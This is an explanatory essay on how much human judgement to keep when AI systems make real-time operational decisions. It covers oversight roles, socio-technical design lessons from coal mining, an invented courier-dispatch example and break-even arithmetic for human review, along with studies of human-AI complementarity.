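# How much human judgement to keep when AI systems make operational decisions in real time

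## Real-time operational decisions and the roles people can hold in them

Operational decisions are the small, frequent decisions that keep a process running. Companies and public operators now let AI systems make many of these, such as which courier collects an order, what a ride costs this minute, and which of two late trains goes first. An operational decision is a real-time decision if it has to take effect before the process moves on, which may be in microseconds or in half an hour.

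Some people approve an AI system's decisions one by one, some watch a screen and step in when something looks wrong, and some write the rules beforehand or read the logs afterwards. How much of this human judgement to keep, and where to put it, is a design question that the usual phrase, "a human in the loop", is too vague to settle.

### Three decisions and their deadlines

A trading firm's program reads price quotes and sends or withdraws orders within a fraction of a second. A price may change before a person has finished reading it. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), advises companies on how closely people should supervise AI. It gives high-speed trading as an example where human approval of each decision is not feasible.

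Delivery platforms make decisions at a slower pace, letting orders collect for a few minutes and then sending out the whole batch. *Marginal-Cost Clustering for Courier Dispatch* (2026) lists what the dispatching program has to decide between batches: which courier carries each order, the sequence of each courier's stops, and the number of couriers on the road. Every order has a promised time window, a courier can hold only a few orders at once, and each extra courier costs money. A person could examine one of these assignments in the time available, but not all of them.

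Train rerouting leaves people the most time to think. When a train runs late, dispatchers reroute and reschedule others so that the delay does not spread. According to *DISPLIB* (2025), a library of test problems for dispatching software, a group of people in a central control room normally still does this by hand. *An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling via Precedence Propagation* (2026) gives 30 to 60 seconds as the typical time limit for a dispatching decision, though the conflict itself can be further off. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a system that the German rail network company was piloting. It computes for at most 60 seconds but usually looks about 20 minutes ahead, since too much changes over a longer period for a plan to hold. It shows each recommendation with the time the dispatcher has left to carry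 it out.

All three differ from one-off decisions such as a criminal sentence or a loan. A judge can adjourn or ask for another document, and a higher court can correct the result. A running process doesn't pause while someone decides, and doing nothing is also a decision, because the order then sits in the shop or the train stands at the signal. Each decision also affects later ones. Once a courier has gone across town, the next batch has to start from there, and if a person moves one order to another courier, the orders behind it shift as well. A loan officer's correction can mostly be judged on one file, but a dispatcher's has to be judged on how the rest of the shift went, which is much harder to measure. Findings about how well judges or loan officers correct an algorithm therefore may not carry over to a control room.

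### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches and can step in. A person over the loop sets the rules and checks the results. Some sources use these terms differently. PDPC uses both "over" and "on" for a supervisor who can take control. The European Commission's expert group on AI also counted intervention during a system's design as "on the loop" in its 2019 definitions, which the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats. The group added that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

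The term "human in the loop" is ambiguous partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate fields. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant someone who authorises a consequential action. Machine-learning engineers used it for people whose feedback helps to train a model. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

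Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no decision, the person is a gate, or "in the loop". If the process continues by default but the person could have prevented or changed the outcome, they are a switch, or "on the loop". The test gives clear answers in awkward cases. Someone whose signature is compulsory is a gate even if they never read what they sign. A supervisor who watches a good decision go through has made no causal difference to it, although they might have vetoed a bad one.

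The distinction matters in real-time work because people get distracted, overloaded or called away. The process stops if an approver is absent, but keeps running unwatched if a supervisor is. Which outcome is worse depends on the process, and a designer who specifies only "human oversight" has not chosen between the two.

Baum and Laux also classify correction by when it happens. Correction is live if the person can act on a decision before it takes effect, however long that takes, so a reviewer who clears a night's decisions before their release in the morning is still correcting live. Correction is delayed when, for example, someone reads the day's logs and adjusts the system for tomorrow. It is made in advance when someone sets the bounds within which the system may act. Only live correction can change a particular decision. "Over the loop" covers the delayed and advance forms. *What UI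 Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who oversee an AI system, classifies its own setting as delayed and predicts that such work will become more common, because periodic review lets oversight scale as systems act more on their own.

The same arrangement for human oversight can be given two opposite labels, and an outsider cannot learn from either what the staff look at or what they may change. The ride-hailing company Grab told PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, the company would need over 800 reviewers working at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone, so it chose what PDPC calls a "human-out-of-the-loop" approach, while continuously reviewing the model. Under Baum and Laux's test, however, the staff who do that reviewing are on the loop,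 in the delayed form, provided they can change the model.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

A deeper fault of the loop labels is that they treat a decision as a single act. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits it into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

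To grade the degree of automation, the three researchers used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s. It applies most directly to choosing and acting. At level 1 the person does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers alternatives, at first a full set, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 it acts alone and tells the person less and less. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes the move from level 5 to level 6 look like one more small step, when it is the point where the computer stops needing the person's approval and goes ahead unless the person stops it. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the four functions, because they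 describe which part of the work the person does, not what happens if the person does nothing.

The table sets out the earlier examples by function and shows how much automation can vary within one decision. The last row comes from *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which compares control rooms for electricity, railways and air traffic.

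| Decision | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading order | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Courier assignment | Program | Program | Program | Courier |
| Train rerouting with DB InfraGO's assistant | Program | Program | Program proposes, dispatcher decides | Dispatcher phones, signal setter carries out |
| Relieving an overloaded power line | Mostly automatic measurement and forecasts | Engineer, with simulation tools | Engineer, mostly from experience | Engineer orders the change |

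In the railway case, DB InfraGO's program takes in the timetable, the trains' positions and the routes already set, works out where trains will get in each other's way, and searches for the plan with the least total delay, weighted by the trains' priority. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the plan is within 10% of the best possible one. The dispatcher then reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains involved on the main control system, judges whether the recommendation is reasonable, and telephones the signal setter, the colleague who controls signals and points in that area. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused under this procedure, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts at once, the periods the company built the assistant for.

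The company plans to put the recommendations inside the control system. The dispatcher will accept one with a click, the signal setter will accept or reject it on another screen, and the two will need to talk only if they disagree. A person will still approve every rerouting, so there will still be a human in the loop. But the fourth function, acting, will be more automated, and Zieger and Richta's account suggests that much of the trouble occurs in that function.

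Systems that all keep a person "in the loop" can also differ in how they handle the third function, choosing. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a power transmission company. It presents several options with evidence for and against each, whereas DB InfraGO's assistant makes a recommendation for the person to accept or reject. Comparing options is different work from judging a ready-made answer, and the designers of GridOptions hoped that it would reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For the same reason, advocates of joint optimisation want organisations to design people's work and the technology together instead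 of perfecting one and fitting the other to it.

### The roles

Once we separate function from timing, we can identify six main roles for a person near such a system.

- The approver receives a proposed decision before it takes effect and can pass it, refuse it or change it.
- The monitor receives a running picture of the process, usually with alarms, and can take control when the system fails or meets something it cannot handle.
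- The overrider receives a decision that the system has already made and can replace it with a different one, which is called an override.
- The handler of referred cases receives only those cases that the system passes to a person instead of deciding (a referral), and makes the decision in each.
- The setter of limits and stopper receives past results and warning signs, and can fix in advance what the system may do or halt it, which sends it into a fallback state such as manual dispatch.
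- The checker receives the records of finished decisions and can change the rules, the model or the staffing for future ones, though not the decisions themselves.

Every decision waits for the approver, and a few wait for the handler of referred cases. In the other roles, the system acts without waiting, and the person has a means of stepping in that may or may not work in practice. The monitor and the overrider are easy to confuse. A monitor watches the whole process and may take it over entirely, while an overrider deals with one decision and leaves the system in charge of the rest.

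One person often holds several of these roles. The operator, the person on duty who is responsible for the running process, may watch, override and stop the system within the same hour. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although the driver may have adjusted the braking sensitivity beforehand. On a single journey, that driver is an approver, an overrider and a setter of limits. Baum and Laux regard this overlap as a problem designers must deal with, since someone who helped make a decision is badly placed to correct it.

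*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight often works only if an organisation divides it among people in different roles. An operator might monitor single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over weeks, and a compliance officer checks that the operators and developers are talking to each other. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop or alter a single output, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts.

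Putting a person in an oversight role does not guarantee that the oversight works. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The person can take over when the system fails, find and correct the system's errors, or correct errors while leaving good decisions alone so reliably that person and system together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers introduce errors of their own. A reviewer who rejects sound decisions along with unsound ones may make the process worse than it would be without a reviewer.

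In an invented example, a grocery-delivery company runs a system that makes 10,000 courier assignments a day. Of these, 2% are bad, meaning that a well-informed dispatcher would have chosen differently and the customer or the company is worse off as a result. A bad assignment costs $10 on average, in refunds, spoiled food and wasted courier time. The setting is fairly ordinary. *The Value of Patience in Online Grocery Shopping* (2025) models a dispatcher of this type, which assigns orders in batches of fixed length and has to get a vehicle to the pickup point within a set delay after the groceries are ready.

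The company could put a person into any of the six roles, which differ in which assignments the person sees, when they see them, and what power they have to change them. The value of each role depends on how much the person improves the result, if at all, weighed against their wages, the time customers spend waiting, and the good assignments the person makes worse.

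## Designing the work and the technology together

The delivery company could buy its dispatching program first and then decide where people fit in, or it could choose the program and design the jobs together. The school of thought called socio-technical design recommends the second approach. It began in British coal mines around 1950, where the same machines gave very different results depending on how the miners divided the work.

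### What mechanisation did to coal teams

In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recounts his early research on coal mining for the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal and ran their own affairs. This ended with longwall mining, in which managers worked a much longer coal face with a larger workforce and gave each man a single task. Supervisors took over coordination and came to rely on coercion.

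Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published their study of longwall working in 1951. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, they found that breaking up the self-organising groups destroyed the social basis of both safety and productivity.

Bamforth had also come across a counter-example in the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where miners had returned to self-managing groups that exchanged jobs and shifts, now using mechanised equipment. Trist remembers low absence, few accidents and high productivity there. The regional board of the newly nationalised coal industry nevertheless stopped the research and objected to any mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. Its members maintained that such groups could never run a longwall face, but Trist's team later found groups doing so in Durham.

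### The Durham comparison

*Alternative Work Organizations*, which revises two chapters of a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall units that worked the same coal seam at neighbouring pits. Both had the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On one shift men undercut the coal and blasted it loose, on the next they shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and on the last they moved the conveyor forward for the next day's cycle.

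At the conventional unit, 38 men worked in 14 groups. Each group had one main task and its own pay account. At the other unit, 41 men formed a single "composite" team, shared one pay packet equally, and rotated tasks and shifts by a system of their own.

| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the shovelling shift | 69% | 5% |
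| Weeks run without losing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the unit's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the lost time at the conventional unit went to work that one group had made for another. The men who cut the coal earned by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some of it for the shovellers to dig out. The shovellers earned by the ton and didn't much care whether their roof props got in the way of the next shift. The company paid for the extra work, so nobody had a reason to complain. In the composite team, men who were careless in these ways would have suffered the consequences themselves.

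The raw output figures exaggerate the difference, because the composite unit had a thicker layer of coal and better haulage. After adjusting for both, Trist and colleagues calculated that the composite unit produced 95% of what it could have and the other unit 78%, which makes the composite unit about 22% better instead of 51%. Trist's later summary gives 25%. The absence figures did not need this adjustment.

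The comparison covered only one pair, and Trist and colleagues accept that the best conventional units would have outproduced the weaker composite ones. They regard the direction of the result as established, but not its size. The composite team had chosen its own members, shared its pay and rotated its jobs, and a single comparison can't show which of these mattered.

A second comparison was between the same composite team and another team at the same pit. Both had the same pay agreement and technology, but the other team's members had mostly settled into fixed jobs. The rotating team extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. But when conditions worsened and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs and hardly changed in the rotating one. Rotation seems to have protected the men from strain more than it raised output. The large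 gap in the first comparison may therefore be due more to shared pay and a shared target than to rotation, though Trist and colleagues don't separate these effects.

### Joint optimisation

The two units in the first comparison had the same machines, so the machines had not determined how the men worked. Better machines alone would not have helped the conventional unit much, because a faster cutter would have left more coal waiting for shovellers who were already behind in most cycles.

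Trist's colleague Fred Emery turned this into the general rule of joint optimisation. Production needs both equipment, which follows the laws of nature, and people, who have purposes of their own, so perfecting either one alone gives a worse result overall.

The delivery company's program makes 200 bad assignments a day. Suppose couriers correct 30 of these by reordering their stops, leaving 170. Suppose also that a supplier offers a program that makes only 180 bad assignments but issues routes that couriers cannot change. If the company tests the two programs without the couriers, it will choose the new one and end up with ten more bad assignments a day.

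### Principles that bear on human judgement

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, set out a list of design principles in 1976 and revised it in 1987. In 2000 the psychologist Chris Clegg restated and extended them for workplaces built around information technology. Several cover matters such as managing the transition to a new system, but the most relevant here concern who gets to use their judgement, and on what.

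Cherns wanted designers to specify no more than is essential, a rule he called minimal critical specification. They should fix what the work must achieve and leave the method to the people who do it. For courier work, this means fixing the promised delivery windows but perhaps letting couriers choose the order of their stops.

Deviations from the plan, which socio-technical writers call variances, should be corrected as close as possible to where they arise. Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a summary of Cherns's 1976 paper, contrasts this with passing problems up the hierarchy. Clegg also wanted people to control problems at source, and added that a good design makes them visible. A delay that a packer notices at once may take 15 minutes to appear on a dispatcher's screen, and by then a courier is already waiting.

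People also need the information and authority that their task requires. Cherns thought information should go first to whoever has to act on it, whereas many companies send it to managers first. *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義* (Morita, 2007), a Japanese history of the principles, lists "power and authority" separately from "information flow", and people can easily have one without the other. *Socio-technical Design* distinguishes semi-autonomous groups, which have the authority to decide but may lack an effective information system, from self-managing groups, which have both. A dispatcher who may override any assignment but cannot see why the program made it has authority without information. A courier who can see that a street is closed but must follow the app lacks the authority to act on what they know. People with authority can also be blamed when a decision goes wrong.

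Finally, tasks should stay whole. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a complete task as one that includes preparation, planning, execution and control, so that the person doing it can see that it matters to someone. Many reviewers of AI output do only the control, which divides the work as sharply as when the coal shovellers did only the execution.

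In real-time operations these principles can conflict with the software, because one courier's freedom to reorder stops may upset the program's plan for the next batch. Shifts at the coal face depended on each other in a similar way, and the composite team handled this by making everyone answerable for the whole cycle. With couriers who never meet, the company would have to do some of this through the app, for example by sending the program the new finishing time whenever a courier changes the route.

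### Two other ways of dividing the work

Designers have more often started from a list of abilities. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They credited people with noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines with speed, force, repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. A designer then gives each task to whichever is better at it.

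*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) reviews the problems with this. A fixed list can't account for changes in who is better placed to do a task, which can happen within an hour. It also encourages designers to give each task entirely to a person or a machine, when the two could work on it together or pass it back and forth. The list also dates quickly, since Fitts assigned pattern recognition to people, but by 2023 machines had already reached human level on many narrow tasks of this kind, and they have taken over more of the list since.

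Some designers skip the list, automate whatever they can, and give people the remainder. Those people then have to deal with the cases the software can't handle and monitor the rest. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, and they also lose practice at the work the machine has taken over. Herrmann warns against leaving people only marginal tasks, but the approach appeals to companies because it requires no decisions about jobs.

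At the delivery company, neither a designer using Fitts's list nor one who automated everything possible would have asked what causes bad assignments. The first would probably have the program calculate the routes and a dispatcher approve them, because the list assigns judgement to people. The second would have dispatchers watch a map and answer calls from angry customers.

### A variance analysis of the delivery company

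Variance analysis is the socio-technical method for finding that out. Trist describes a nine-step version from a project that began in 1964 at the Hunsfoss paper mill in Norway, where a group of workers, technicians and supervisors diagnosed the faults of their own department.

They began with an overview and a list of the operations that change the material or product. They then looked for the key variances, those that significantly affect the quantity or quality of output or its operating or social costs, and made a table of how much control anyone had over each. Next they asked people how they saw their own roles and examined maintenance, suppliers, customers and company policy. Finally, they proposed changes. They returned to earlier steps as needed.

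For the delivery company, the operations are taking an order, packing it, assigning a courier, collecting the order, riding to the customer and handing it over. The company would then sort its 200 daily bad assignments by cause, using its records, customer complaints and interviews with packers and couriers. The figures below are invented.

| What goes wrong | Cases a day | Where it arises | Who sees it first | Who can correct it now | Role in the new design |
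|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order not packed when the courier arrives | 70 | Shop | Packer | Dispatcher, once the courier is already waiting | Packer overrides the collection time |
| Load too big for the courier's bicycle | 30 | Order data without weights | Packer | Dispatcher, after the courier refuses it | Packer overrides the choice of vehicle |
| Street closed or entrance wrong | 40 | Map data | Courier | Courier, against instructions | Courier overrides the order of stops |
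| Bicycle breaks down | 20 | Street | Courier | Dispatcher, by telephone | Dispatcher handles the referred case |
| Storm or football match swamps a district | 30 | Outside the company | Dispatcher | Nobody, as the program keeps taking orders | Dispatcher sets limits or stops new orders |
| Program underestimates travel times in one district | 10 | Model | Analyst, in the week's records | Engineers, if someone tells them | Analyst checks past decisions |

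Packers or couriers are the first to see 160 of the 200 cases, and dispatchers are the first to see 30. If the company had required a dispatcher to approve every assignment, the dispatcher would have seen the same order and map data as the program and could not have known about the late packing or the closed street. With these figures, the analysis leads to a design without an approver. A different business might well need one, for example if some orders contained medicines and the approver had the prescription.

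The table also helps estimate costs. At $10 a case, late packing alone wastes $700 a day, so a button that lets packers report a delay is worth building if it costs much less than that and packers use it. Whether they use it depends partly on how they are paid. A packer paid by the number of orders finished has little reason to stop and report a delay, just as the coal cutter had little reason to clear up after himself.

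Each new role also needs limits. A courier may reorder their own stops, since most of the consequences fall on their own route, but should not hand an order to another courier without the dispatcher, who can see both routes. The courier whose bicycle breaks down must refer the case to the dispatcher. A packer or courier might also make a good assignment worse, which a table of this kind does not measure.

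### Applications to AI

AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, is the largest current attempt to apply these ideas to real-time operations. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, set out the project's requirements for giving people and AI well-defined roles. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who wrote the project's conceptual framework, add that operators should keep learning on the job. They suggest that an AI assistant could help by explaining its advice, letting operators explore alternatives, requiring them to contribute something before it answers, or showing them patterns and biases in their past decisions.

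The project works with three levels of control: full human control, full AI control, and a level in between where people and AI learn from each other. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report on the year to September 2025, describes a shared tool for control rooms, simulators for all three networks, and 62 performance measures with 12 test scenarios. The team also wrote procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The results in the report concern algorithms. For example, a program trained to imitate good decisions outperformed others trained by trial and error. The report gives no results for operators, so the project has not yet reported a test of its ideas about human work, though it has the tools to run one.

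Herrmann studies slower work, predictive maintenance, in which AI estimates when a machine will need repair. From two case studies he derives ten patterns for fitting such a system into an organisation. For example, specialists from several departments might interpret its output together or revise the rules for when it raises a warning. He calls this keeping the organisation in the loop. In his view, companies can either use only AI that has proved highly reliable, or use less reliable AI and depend on close human oversight. The success of the second strategy depends on the quality of the oversight, which Herrmann doesn't measure. He presents his patterns as possible variations, not as best practice, and doesn't test which of them give better results.

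*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on the quality of oversight as a job. It describes four workshops, each with three people from psychology or computer science, who had to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer on which the AI was likely to give undeserved points, or to settle borderline cases. Some liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which should worry an employer because there is no reason to expect the errors to be in those tests.

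The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and the AI's reasoning, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to others doing the same work. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. From this they derive twelve considerations for designing the screens that overseers use.

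Job quality matters for the quality of oversight as well as for the overseers' comfort. Faas and colleagues adopt an earlier analysis in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to judge when to do so, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can supply the power and the knowledge and still get poor oversight from someone who is tired or has stopped caring. The argument is plausible, and the Durham absence figures are consistent with it. But the workshop participants only drew their screens on paper, and nobody tested whether overseers using such screens would catch more errors.

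Of all this work, only the Durham studies compared how people actually performed under different designs, and they did so with coal.

### Objections

The approach is hard to test because a company can't easily keep everything else the same while it reorganises people's jobs. When researchers introduced self-managing groups in one section of an American coal mine in the 1970s, the results were good, but miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those inside it, and the attempt to extend the method to the whole mine failed. Trist attributes some such setbacks to unconscious envy of the innovators, which makes his theory difficult to disprove.

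Digital operations make testing easier than it was underground. A delivery company records every assignment, and could introduce the new roles at ten randomly chosen depots and compare those depots with ten others. Resentment between depots could still distort the comparison, but the company would have twenty depots to compare instead of a single pair.

The principles are also loosely specified. Nobody has supplied a formula for "joint optimisation" that weighs a percentage point of absence against a ton of coal. Grote (2002) proposes competent handling of uncertainties as a practical sign that an organisation has achieved it, but someone still has to judge what counts as competent. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* illustrates Clegg's principles with a customer-service system run by several teams, which does not show that the principles are right. The University of St Andrews handbook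 *Socio-technical Systems* adds that many of the methods reflect the time and place they came from. The principles work better as a list of questions than as a procedure that leads to one answer. Variance analysis is the most definite part, and two teams that analysed the same depot would probably produce similar tables, though they might not design the same roles.

Designing the work and the technology together takes time and effort. In Durham, management and unions negotiated for a year before the composite system could start. Herrmann accepts that managers will need convincing that organisational design is worth the extra effort, and thinks it is most worthwhile in companies that want to keep improving. A company may reasonably decide against it for a process that rarely goes wrong or whose errors have minor consequences.

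The approach has done worst where owners were unwilling to share control or wanted fewer staff. The National Coal Board received the Durham results in 1958 and did not dispute them, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and took no action. Weavers at a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, organised themselves into groups with great success, but other mill owners declined to copy them. The textile union's leader told Trist this was because the owners did not want to share power. Trist also reports a study of a large organisation in which only 2 of 90 work teams survived a decade. Layoffs disrupted many of the teams, and others faded after the manager who started them left, however well they had done financially.

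Defenders can reply that self-managing teams save on supervision. The composite system in Durham made one of three shift managers unnecessary. Trist also cites the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, which in the early 1950s had only 70 foremen for 12,000 workers, organised in large self-governing gangs. It paid far higher wages than its competitors and still had lower unit costs. Management later dismantled the arrangement, and Trist thought this was again because it shared too much power. A delivery company that wants fewer dispatchers could also find the variance table attractive, since it moves most corrections to packers and couriers. But few of those corrections will happen unless the company pays for the time they take and accepts that couriers will sometimes depart from the program's route.

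## When a human check improves decisions

A short formula shows whether the delivery company gains by letting people change the program's assignments.

### The gain from one review

Suppose a dispatcher reviews each assignment before it takes effect. The average gain to the company from one review is:

> (error rate × catch rate × loss per error) − ((1 − error rate) × spoil rate × loss per spoilt decision) − cost of review and delay

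The error rate is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects. The spoil rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes for the worse. The two losses are the cost of leaving a wrong decision in place and the cost of replacing a right decision with a wrong one, including any disruption to later orders. The last term covers the reviewer's wages and the cost of the delay.

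The company's program gets 2% of its 10,000 daily assignments wrong. Suppose the dispatchers correct 60% of these and spoil 1% of the good ones, and that either kind of mistake costs $10. A review takes 15 seconds, which costs $0.10 at a wage of $24 an hour, not counting any cost of delay. Each day, the dispatchers correct 120 bad assignments, saving $1,200. They also spoil 98 of the 9,800 good ones, which costs $980, and reviewing all 10,000 assignments costs another $1,000, so the company loses $780 a day by checking.

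These dispatchers leave 99% of the good assignments alone. But there are 49 good assignments for every bad one, so spoiling even 1% of the good ones does a lot of damage. At this error rate, the dispatchers would have to catch 99% of the bad assignments for the company to break even.

Setting the gain to zero and solving for the error rate gives the break-even point, above which review pays:

> (spoil rate × loss per spoilt decision + cost of review) ÷ (catch rate × loss per error + spoil rate × loss per spoilt decision)

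For the delivery company this is $0.20 ÷ $6.10, or about 3.3%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.3% |
| Catch rate of 30% | 6.5% |
| Catch rate of 15% | 12.5% |
| Spoil rate of 3% | 6.3% |
| Review costs nothing | 1.6% |
| An error costs $1,000, a spoilt decision still $10 | 0.03% |
| Both cost $1,000 | 1.7% |

The 15% catch rate is plausible. In the company's variance table, dispatchers were the first to see only 30 of the 200 daily bad assignments. If they caught only those, their catch rate would be 15%.

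A better program makes review less worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 1% and the dispatchers stay as good as they were, the daily loss from checking grows from $780 to $1,390. The break-even point may also rise, because engineers tend to fix the obvious errors first and the rest are harder for a reviewer to spot.

High stakes favour human review only when a program's error costs much more than a needless correction. If it costs a hundred times as much, review saves money even when the program errs only once in 3,000 decisions. If both cost $1,000, the reviewer's wages hardly matter, but the break-even error rate is still 1.7%, because the reviewer's mistakes cost as much as the program's.

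### What the reviewer has to add

The formula compares a system under human review with the same system without review. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and system together to outperform either one alone. Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. That is a weaker test, and of little help to a company that could let the system decide by itself.

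*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a condition for complementarity, where a person and a system together are more accurate than either alone. The proof assumes that any answer they agree on stands, so only disagreements can make a difference. If the system is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats both exactly when the person corrects more of the system's errors than they spoil of its right answers. This is the gain formula when all errors cause equal losses and review causes none.

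They then examine seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and made a final diagnosis. The studies' counts of right and wrong answers at each step give the catch and spoil rates below. The break-even column assumes equal losses and a review that takes no time or money.

| Task | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Break-even error rate | Accuracy compared with AI alone |
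|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | −3.0 points |
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | −3.6 points |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | −5.6 points |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | +4.3 points |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | +7.3 points |
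| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | +10.4 points |

The delivery company's assumed spoil rate of 1% looks optimistic compared with these figures. Diagnosis is harder than judging most courier routes, but the clinicians were experts and had no need to hurry. The X-ray result is the most impressive, but it is also the least certain because it comes from only 288 decisions.

In the last three studies the clinicians were more accurate than the AI on their own, and the combination beat both. In the other four the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians made its answers worse. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that explanation well. Its radiologists caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, more than the clinicians did in two of the studies where the combination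 beat both. They did worse than the AI because they also gave the wrong answer in a fifth of the cases it got right.

A reviewer and a system cannot do better together than either would alone if they have the same information and make the same errors. The delivery company's packers and couriers see things that are missing from the program's data, so they may be able to improve its decisions. A reviewer who has the same data but reasons differently can also help, because two parties who err on different cases can in principle correct each other.

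Even when people and AI systems make different errors, a human check helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. In the study of bleeding risk, the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in only 7% of cases, so always picking the right one would have given 93% accuracy. The AI alone was 83% accurate, and the clinicians who saw its answers were 78% accurate.

When a person and an AI system disagree, asking how sure each one is isn't enough to decide which to follow. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers parties whose confidence is well calibrated, so that when they are 70% sure, they are right 70% of the time. It shows that any rule for combining their answers that is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain. To do better,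 a company has to learn which party tends to be right in which kinds of disagreement. It could learn this from a record of past disagreements and how they turned out.

People also tend to count shared information twice. If a dispatcher and the program rely on the same traffic feed, the program's agreement is weak evidence, but it may feel like independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake. In the model, AI advice always helps when the overlap in information is small. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak system leaves the person worse off than no advice would, and only a sufficiently capable system makes up for the double counting.

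### The average result across experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected every experiment they could find that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, provided 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

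On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), though much better than people alone (g = +0.64). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54).

In one experiment in the collection, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At recognising birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

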